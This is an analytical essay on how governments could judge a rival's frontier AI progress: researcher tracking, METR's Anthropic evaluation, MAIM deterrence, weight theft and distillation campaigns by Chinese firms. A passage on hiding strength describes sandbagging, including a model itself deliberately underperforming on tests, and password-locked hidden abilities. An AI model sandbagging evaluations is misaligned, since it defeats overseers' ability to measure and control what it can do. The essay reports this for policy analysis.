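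Research papers are more informative about ability because they describe methods and often include test results, but a developer chooses what to publish and when. Silence can also be a clue. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, suggest that governments track AI experts and notice when they disappear from public view or stop publishing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier models or advanced chips. That group is small enough to follow by name. Amy Zegart's research assistant found records for 201 DeepSeek contributors using public sources, so making a starting list takes little work.

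A disappearance is harder to interpret. A researcher may stop publishing because they have joined a secret state project, taken a better-paid job at a hedge fund, or have an employer that has started to guard its methods. If thirty people from four companies stopped publishing in the same month and moved to the same city, an analyst would have good reason to suspect a new project but would still not know how good its model was. Job advertisements don't reveal that either. They can show that a company wants engineers who have run very large clusters, which indicates what it hopes to build.

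Outsiders have learned a fair amount about DeepSeek from leaks, including its allocation of Huawei chips and a failed training run. Whistleblowers could reveal more, but they would take a great risk. Scher and Thiergart imagine a programme that offers them asylum and a reporting channel that can withstand intense state surveillance.

A human source with the right job could supply the internal test results and describe how much the model helps the company's researchers. Few employees would know both, and a source's opinion of a model is less useful than its scores. Access to the developer's networks could provide the records themselves or, in the extreme case, the weights. With the weights, the agency could test the model as it would any open-weight one.

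A very capable model should also have visible effects on a country's economy or armed forces. Scher and Thiergart expect countries to deploy powerful AI widely because the benefits would be so large. But they say outsiders may struggle to detect its use in hacking and AI research. In *AI 2027*, the decisive models are used mainly for AI research.

An analyst can also extend the trend in a rival's earlier releases, which works as long as progress is steady. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a case in which it would have failed. It uses a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose benchmark scores imply 2.86 further doublings:

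12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours.

At the earlier pace, two months would have raised the horizon to only about 20 hours. The 87-hour figure was converted from other benchmarks rather than measured directly, so the size of the jump is uncertain. But Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the launch, and a foreign analyst who extended the trend during those weeks would probably have underestimated the model by a wide margin.

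Scher and Thiergart's catalogue for MIRI rates how feasible many such methods are. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. Its times cover both designing a method and putting it into use.

| Method | Rating | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible or infrared, to find datacentres | High | Under 1 year |
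| Following the money spent on chips and materials | High | Under 1 year |
| Human sources, to find secret AI projects or sites | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors' interviews with staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Test results reported by the developer | High | Under 1 year |
| Judging deployed models by their effects or by testing them | Medium | 1–3 years |
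| Cyber espionage to judge a model used only internally | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Proving that a test has drawn out a model's full ability | Medium | 1–5 years |

These ratings are generous. Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions "very optimistic", and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Even a highly rated method might not settle the question. They think self-reported results deserve very little confidence on their own, and that it may be impossible to prove the full ability of sufficiently advanced systems.

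The easier methods mostly locate projects or depend on the rival's cooperation. Interviews, for example, require a treaty allowing foreign inspectors to question Chinese engineers in a neutral place. Methods that could assess an unreleased model without the rival's permission are harder to carry out, and Scher and Thiergart warn that such a model is more difficult to monitor than one in public use.

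### Why better algorithms are harder to see than buildings

A datacentre takes about two years to build and shows up in satellite images, whereas a better way to train a model may consist of a few ideas. Engineers can test them in small experiments that look like any other work, and a researcher who changes jobs can carry them to the next employer without taking any files.

DeepSeek's V3 shows how much such an idea can save. Because only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, training it took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If every parameter had been active, the same training data would have required

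6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 18 times as much. This overstates the benefit, because a model that used all its parameters would probably perform somewhat better. But a developer that didn't know how to build models this way would have got a noticeably weaker one from the same chips, and its datacentre would have looked the same.

An agency that misses such an improvement will underestimate what a rival can do with its hardware. Suppose a Chinese company finds a method that gets the same result with a third of the compute. Its 100-megawatt site can now do what used to take 300 megawatts, without any new hardware. Outsiders may work this out if the company releases a model that is surprisingly good for its training budget, as they did with V3. If the company releases nothing, they have to learn about the method from someone who knows it.

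Even inspectors in every datacentre would not solve this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what V3 used, and groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues still expect better algorithms to make models below the limit more capable, so the treaty would also restrict some AI research. Compliance checks would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, since counting chips cannot show what researchers have discovered.

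### What an invited evaluator could find out

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had far better access than a foreign agency could normally get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

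METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This measure is broader than the research speed-up in *AI 2027*, which excludes gains from extra compute. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analytical choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

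An outsider would have struggled to see the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of internal models made that argument untenable. Well-informed people had also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

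METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but according to a note at the top, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

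Anthropic's public account was less candid than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic, which had invited METR's evaluation and read much the same evidence, disagreed.

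An agency has some advantages over METR. It might intercept conversations that no company would show an evaluator, it need not respect redactions, and it may only have to establish that a rival is ahead, which takes less precision. But METR had willing interviewees and clean data, and the figures it considered believable still ranged from 1.3 to 3, a ratio of about 2.3. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain and DeepCent speed-ups of 25 and 10 in August 2027, a ratio of 2.5. A similar uncertainty about DeepCent would be almost as large as the difference between the two companies.

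The US government can at least get good evidence about American companies' models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. American analysts assessing Chinese models would have to find substitutes for nearly everything METR received.

### Deterrence that depends on seeing the rival

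Some strategists want to base deterrence on this kind of knowledge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage any project that came close. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then strikes on datacentres. A state that expected this would have less reason to race.

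MAIM requires much better intelligence than mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, which is hard to miss, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it needs to know roughly how far along the project is.

Hendrycks has suggested that a state could watch for a threshold he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. In a post quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he expected a recursion to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

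*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons for this confidence. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, so a well-resourced state can get their information. Intelligence services need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, since that is already their job. And in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

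Large datacentres are hard to hide, but finding one does not show whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. Some training may not need a large datacentre, since Moonshot appears to have trained K3 on about 6 megawatts' worth of chips. The claim about lax security matters more, because a state that could read a rival's internal files could learn about a recursion directly. How much an agency could learn about Chinese laboratories this way depends on whether they are as easy to penetrate as American ones.

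In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because China's leading companies have close ties to a state that faces few limits on domestic counterintelligence. If so, China could see American projects better than the United States could see Chinese ones, and deterrence between the two would not be very mutual.

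Arnold mainly objects that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, compute and datacentres. He would add algorithms, architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, any of which might produce a sudden advance. He warns that America might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack, or might miss a powerful new architecture and do nothing. He cites R1 as an algorithmic surprise, but it is an imperfect example because DeepSeek had already published much of its method.

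He also worries about speed and the number of laboratories to watch. At least a dozen in the United States are building frontier models, some at several sites. Spying could make matters worse, because an agency that penetrates a laboratory to monitor it can also steal what it finds, and the victim can't easily tell whether the aim was monitoring or theft.

MIRI criticizes the line that states are supposed to watch. A model that is good at ordinary programming is probably also useful for AI research, so a company can move from acceptable work to a recursion without building anything new. The speed-up from AI also rises gradually, so there may be no single step that looks like a violation. After training, further work and better software around a model can make it considerably more capable in ways its developers do not fully foresee. A foreign government would have to track all these changes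 from outside the company.

MIRI also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. In that paper, the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on espionage alone. But the threat applies when a rival crosses the line, and without inspections the state may not be able to tell when that has happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and would push states towards early or mistaken attacks with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would encourage remedies such as inspections, agreed ways to verify the location of chips, and regular talks. If a recursion were too fast to catch, the same measures could support a line drawn at an earlier stage of development. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. Rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive a cyberattack on America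 must be to bring nuclear retaliation, even though nobody has specified the threshold.

The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. An attack that caused a national blackout would be obvious to the victim, even if the threshold for retaliation were vague. With a secret AI project, a state would be uncertain about both the threshold and what its rival was doing. The argument that every race has this problem is probably true, but it implies that states might have to decide on sabotage with poor information.

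Full automation of AI research would be easier to recognise than a doubling in pace, since people inside the company would see AI systems doing nearly all the work. An outside agency would hear about it only if one of those people talked or if it was reading their files. Even with full cooperation, METR needed eleven weeks, which would be a large part of a recursion that lasted six months.

Barnett and Scher agree that threats of sabotage are stable only when states can see each other's projects well. They think that visibility is probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They add that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. A company that improved its security for ordinary reasons could therefore weaken deterrence.

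Some analysts doubt that missing a rival's model would be fatal. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, given that America and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country which automated its research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. If they are right, a wrong estimate is most dangerous when the decisive work is happening inside a company.

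### Hiding strength and exaggerating it

A developer that expected sabotage or tighter export controls would have good reason to look weak. The simplest way is to release nothing, or to release an older or smaller model and keep the best one for its own researchers. Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that a state might also spread false information to make its progress look slower. China would gain if America believed it, but America might react badly if it discovered the deception.

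A developer can also release a model that hides some of its ability. Barnett and Scher list two known techniques. In sandbagging, the developer (or the model itself) deliberately underperforms on tests. In password-locking, the model is less helpful unless the user supplies a particular phrase. Testers who have the weights have a better chance of detecting either technique, because they can retrain the model and see whether hidden abilities appear. Even then, test results show only the minimum a model can do, and testers can't prove that nothing remains hidden because nobody knows how to establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

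Exaggeration is more common at present, mostly for commercial reasons. Developers want customers, investors and recruits, so they choose flattering benchmarks, as Moonshot did when it published K3's results. Outsiders can correct such claims within days or weeks if the model has been released. But if a company announced a breakthrough that existed only in its laboratory, an agency would have to judge the claim partly by the company's reputation. Governments also have reason to exaggerate if they want to discourage a rival from racing or persuade it that export controls have failed.

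AI companies keep much of their work secret for reasons unrelated to deceiving a foreign state. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to protect itself from competitors. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios suggested that other American companies might become wary of showing their most capable models. A Chinese analyst would then have less to test, and might easily mistake the companies' fear of their own government for an attempt to deceive China.

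### Whether China holds back stronger models

Some security experts suspect that China's best models are not public. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese quite possibly "have things privately that are really, really good", and called it arrogant to assume otherwise. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Neither offered data, but Perez was more careful because he allowed for error in either direction.

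In a weak sense they are certainly right, because every developer has a model for some time before releasing it. If the American official was correct that DeepSeek had already trained V4 by 23 February 2026, the company had it for at least two months before the preview came out on 24 April. The lag between two companies' internal models therefore depends on how long each waited:

internal lag = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay.

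Suppose that the American company always waits a month and a half, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. V4 came out about eight months after the American model it matched, and K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index. The internal lags would then be:

| How long the Chinese company waited | V4 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 9.5 months behind | 3 months behind |
| 2 months | 7.5 months behind | 1 month behind |
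| 6 months | 3.5 months behind | 3 months ahead |

Release delays of a couple of months on both sides roughly cancel out. A secret delay of six months would matter a great deal, especially for K3, where it would put China ahead. The stronger version of the claim holds only if the delay is much longer in China than in America.

The behaviour of Chinese AI companies suggests that they aren't holding back much stronger models. Moonshot went from Kimi K2 to K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K3 in about a year. DeepSeek released previews of both R1 and V4 before it had final versions. Companies trying to win users from OpenAI and Anthropic have little to gain by withholding their best models for half a year, particularly when chips are scarce and a competitor may release something better. DeepSeek also acknowledged that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier, and Z.ai's founder warned that the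 gap might be widening. Both statements could be deceptive, but they fit the test results.

A separate state project is harder to rule out. K3 needed perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, and China's smuggled stock alone is probably many times larger, so a ministry could set aside enough for a model of that size without noticeably reducing the national total. A secret model far better than K3 would need much more compute, better methods or both. It would probably also need some of the researchers now at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose colleagues might notice their absence. No public evidence points to such a project, but a careful one would leave little.

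American agencies may also have misjudged the models that China did release. Axios reported in June 2026 that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with American ones faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. If that is right, the agencies were too optimistic about America's lead even where they could test the models, and they have less evidence to correct such mistakes when a model stays private.

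Much of what outsiders know about Chinese AI depends on Chinese companies publishing their models' weights. Arnold counts this openness among America's few intelligence advantages. With the weights, CAISI could test V4 on its own servers with questions that DeepSeek had never seen. Epoch AI could count V3's active parameters and check whether its training cost was believable, and Unemployment Labs could identify the chips behind V4 and K3.

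If the companies offered their models only over the internet, testers could still measure them, but less reliably. A developer could record the questions, refuse foreign accounts or change the model between tests. Scher and Thiergart consider repeating the tests later to see whether the results still match, and rate the feasibility of this as medium. They are unsure how well it would work against a developer that was trying to cheat. Outsiders could not retrain the model to look for hidden abilities or obtain the fingerprint that identified its training chips.

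If the companies stopped offering their best models abroad altogether, their last releases would still show their minimum capability, but that estimate would soon be out of date. American models took about eight months to advance from GPT-5, which V4 matched, to GPT-5.5. After eight months without a release, a Chinese company could have made the same progress or almost none, and foreign testers would have no new model to test to find out which. The decision to stop releasing models abroad would be weak evidence either way, since Alibaba already keeps some models closed and any company that wants to charge for access has a reason to do the same.

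## Detecting stolen weights and large-scale copying

A developer that keeps its best model in-house can still lose it to a thief. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an American company notices such a theft within a morning and has no doubt who was responsible. Whether that is realistic depends partly on whether the thief took the weights file or a research secret that one engineer can tell another in a sentence. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

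The entries below are rough judgements about how each loss might come to light:

| Loss | Who could notice | By what trace | How soon | Confidence in naming a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | The developer, or later anyone who can examine the thief's model | A very large transfer of data, or a family resemblance between models | Hours if monitoring works, otherwise months or never | Low without secret intelligence |
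| Research secret | The developer's security staff or counterintelligence officers | One person's contacts, messages or documents | Often months or years | High if they catch the person, otherwise low |
| Abilities, by distillation | The company whose servers run the model | Repetitive requests from linked accounts | Sometimes while it is still going on | High for the company, lower for its government |

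### Noticing that the weights have gone

The developer has the best chance of noticing a theft of weights, because the file is large and normally stays where it is. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A company that monitors data leaving its datacentres could plausibly spot a transfer of that size within hours. In January 2026, specialists compared laboratories' security to a start-up's. If they were right, many laboratories may not monitor transfers that closely.

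An unusual transfer doesn't show who ordered it. Investigators can compare the intrusion with earlier ones, but they would usually want evidence from the thief's side, such as an intercepted message about the file, before naming a government with confidence. An agency that could already collect such evidence might learn of the theft before the victim did, but other agencies would need time to gain that access.

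No government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The main American accusations of 2026 concern distillation, which CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as a way around companies' defences for their weights. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. The victim might not know, and an agency that learned of a theft by reading a rival's messages would not want to reveal that it could read them.

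### Recognising a stolen model

If a thief releases a stolen model, perhaps after training it further, the victim may be able to recognise it using tests that researchers developed to trace the parentage of open-weight models. People constantly modify these models and publish the results, and *modelDNA* (2026) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no stated parentage. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes tests that compare weights from tests that need only a model's answers.

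Comparing weights is difficult because unrelated models can look alike. Most language models are stacks of blocks, each of which adds its result to its input, and training such a stack produces a similar pattern in every model. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove this shared pattern and score the similarity of what is left, block by block. They then compare the score with those of models known to be independent.

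In tests on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and some simpler networks, every descendant scored higher than every non-descendant. The descendants included models that had been trained further, compressed or trimmed. The non-descendants included distilled models, which imitate the original's answers but do not inherit its weights. In a separate check on public versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, Thakur and Khoury correctly identified three related models and seven unrelated ones.

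These results are very good, but they come from small or old models. The test also needs the weights of both models, which must have compatible designs. An American developer would have its own weights but could get the suspect's only if the suspect had published them or somebody had obtained them in secret.

Two published models can be compared quickly. The *modelDNA* tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-parameter model, whose full file is about 15 gigabytes. It returns one of eight verdicts with a probability, and abstains if the evidence is unclear. That would be useful when accusing a foreign state, because a confident mistake could be worse than no answer.

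Judging ancestry from behaviour is less reliable. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models considered most likely to come next. One trial used five models that DeepSeek had made by training other developers' open-weight models on R1's answers. The method ranked the true parent first in one case and second in the other four. Such a result would help an investigator narrow the search but would be a poor basis for sanctions.

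The similarity scores also show how a behavioural test could accuse the wrong company. Wu and colleagues found these averages, with a correction for differences in vocabulary in the second column:

| Pair of models | Raw similarity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Trained further from the same parent | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Other models from the same developer | 0.38 | 0.28 |
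| No known relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Two models with no common ancestor looked at least as similar as two with the same parent, because they had been trained on the same text. Even an exact copy can be hard to distinguish from a different model once it has been heavily compressed. Such copies had similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.85 with their originals, while the most similar pair of different models scored 0.81.

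These methods work only if outsiders can examine the thief's model. If the thief uses it only internally, outsiders can't compare its weights or query it. The thief might still train a public model on the stolen model's answers, but Thakur and Khoury's test would classify the public model as distilled and therefore not a descendant.

A behavioural test might show that the thief's public model resembles an American model that nobody outside its developer had used. This would be suspicious, because ordinary distillation could not directly explain it. But models from one developer resemble each other almost as much as models with the same parent do, so the thief could claim to have copied one of the company's released models. An investigator would struggle to prove otherwise.

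So the tests work best on a thief who publishes the model. A state that wanted the model for hacking, weapons or AI research would have little reason to publish it. If the victim missed the transfer, an agency would have to rely on human sources, intercepts or an unexplained jump in the rival's abilities, which could also come from better methods.

### Research secrets

A research secret can pass between two people without leaving any record, so the victim usually has to find whoever leaked it. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Investigators who catch a leaker may find messages or payments that let them identify the buyer, such as a foreign company or intelligence service, with high confidence.

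The rival's later work is much weaker evidence. For example, nobody could have told from R1's weights whether DeepSeek had worked out its method alone or had heard which approach was promising. A hint that one approach works could save months of failed experiments, but independent discovery is also common in AI research because many people are trying similar things.

### What Anthropic saw

Distillation leaves far more evidence, because the copier has to keep using servers that somebody else controls. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

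Nathan Lambert estimates that these exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. Applying that rate to each company separately gives a very uneven picture:

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, at Lambert's rate | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | Request records that led to particular researchers |
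| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | Request records that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 120–325 billion | Request records, infrastructure, and timing that matched its published product plans |

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would have looked innocent on its own. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and had synchronised timing. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces useful material for training a reasoning model.

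Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. The links to individual employees are strong evidence if Anthropic described them accurately. But it published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders could not check them. None of the three accused companies had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the story.

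Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. In the same post, it argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copying and so shouldn't count as evidence against the controls. But according to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks on their models that month, and Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini.

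The MiniMax case is the most useful for judging what states can know, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic put out a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An American company's request logs therefore contained information about an unreleased Chinese model, including which skills its makers wanted to improve and roughly when. A government with access to those logs would learn something it could not learn from satellites or released models, though it still wouldn't know how well the training had worked.

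No company sees all of the copying. Requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud service go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model developers. CNAS points out that when a campaign is spread across several providers, each sees only part of it. Companies could combine what they know, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law permits. The known totals are therefore probably too low.

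### Washington's accusations and the replies

On 23 April 2026, the day before DeepSeek released its preview of V4, Michael Kratsios wrote in a White House memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He promised to share information with American companies about the tactics and actors involved. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security.

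Anthropic had named the same three companies, so it is hard to tell how much the government had discovered for itself. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy had already denied the accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

Kratsios made a more specific claim on 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He wrote that the government had information that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which let it switch between ways of accessing them. The information about the platform might have come from a source inside the company or from a provider's logs, but Kratsios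 didn't say where he got it.

Several AI researchers called the accusations "political" and "reckless". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports their complaint that the government had shown no evidence. They also argued that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. But a company could have copied from Claude without breaking copyright law, and an agency would want to know about it either way.

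Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. The reply is only partly convincing, because Anthropic had first released Fable 5 in June, 37 days before K3, and Xian's count leaves out the days it was available before export controls led Anthropic to withdraw it.

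Even 37 days is too short for K3's main training run, which probably took two to three months. But developers usually train on other models' answers near the end, and this stage can be quick. Turning V3 into R1 through further training, for example, cost about a twentieth as much as training V3. MiniMax had shown that a company could start collecting answers from a new model within a day. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers to finish K3, but not to build most of it.

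Some support for Kratsios came in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentioned one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The same month, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made from over 3,500 accounts between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about nine times the February total for all three companies, and an average of around 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in February.

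The government set out its fullest case on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They repeated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3, and listed the American models that several of the companies had copied from. They wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a cautious phrase that falls short of accusing Beijing of ordering the copying or helping with it.

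One of the advisory's lists is hard to believe as written. NSA, CISA and FBI include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after V3 and R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to those models, or may have combined evidence from different periods. This doesn't undermine the advisory's main claim, since the agencies could have sound records of the copying and still match them to the wrong model. But the rest of the advisory's evidence is mostly secret, and a visible mistake or ambiguity makes the fine detail harder to trust.

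In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. The companies they asked for documents included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies could explain how American firms use Chinese models but would know little about how Chinese firms train them. The committees also received classified briefings and drew on the September advisory, so their conclusion is not fully independent of what the agencies had already said.

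The select committee had earlier called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In the same report, the committee estimated America's lead at about three months, compared with the often-cited 18.

### How much of China's progress copying explains

The public evidence makes it likely that several Chinese companies trained on American models' answers on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence of how far behind they would otherwise be, and the token estimates give only a rough idea. CNAS compares the estimated 150 to 400 billion copied tokens with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for one stage of R1's training, in which the model imitates good answers. CNAS concludes that even a third of the copied tokens would exceed that by orders of magnitude.

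The comparison is weaker than it looks because an equal third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is closer to one order of magnitude, and the companies did not take equal shares. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's exchanges come to at most 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than it used for that stage of R1, while MiniMax's come to far more. These totals cover only what Anthropic detected on its own model, so DeepSeek may have taken much more from other models.

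Measuring how much the copied data helped a Chinese model would require training the same model twice, once with that data and once without. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the original model nor its training data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers also use American models in other ways, such as grading their own model's answers, so the result for one method might not apply to the others.

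Test scores don't settle the question of copying either. DeepSeek's V4 did much better on science than on abstract reasoning, which could mean that DeepSeek copied the skills that are easiest to copy. It could equally mean that DeepSeek, with limited chips, worked on the skills its customers pay for. CNAS accepts that outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart.

Some indirect evidence suggests that copying helps a good deal. Companies in a fiercely competitive market have put great effort into it, and would probably have stopped if it didn't work. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Epoch AI has measured improvements on particular benchmarks in published distilled models.

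Copying also cannot explain the design that let V3 use only a small part of its parameters at a time, or how well DeepSeek ran its chips. Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities* reports that even the April memorandum included a caveat that such copying may not fully reproduce the original model's performance, though it can produce cheaper models that look competitive on selected benchmarks.

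Distillation has probably shortened China's lag, mainly by improving reasoning, coding and agent work in the last stages of training. The number of months saved is unknown. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese development, a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. Just Security, which favours strong action against the companies, also acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory.

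This uncertainty affects forecasts of the lag. Better defences at American companies could set Chinese companies back by months if they depend heavily on copying, but would have little effect if they copy mostly to save money. Keeping a model unreleased has a similar effect, since outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query. A rival that relied on distillation alone would therefore tend to follow the public frontier, and could fall far behind the internal one without the gap appearing in either side's test scores.

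### Same-morning detection

Anthropic's experience with distillation makes the quick detection in *AI 2027* look somewhat more plausible. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way, even though MiniMax was trying not to be noticed. But MiniMax made over 13 million requests, which gave Anthropic many chances to see a pattern, while the thieves in the scenario need less than two hours. An alarm on outgoing data could still catch them that morning if it was working and somebody acted on it.

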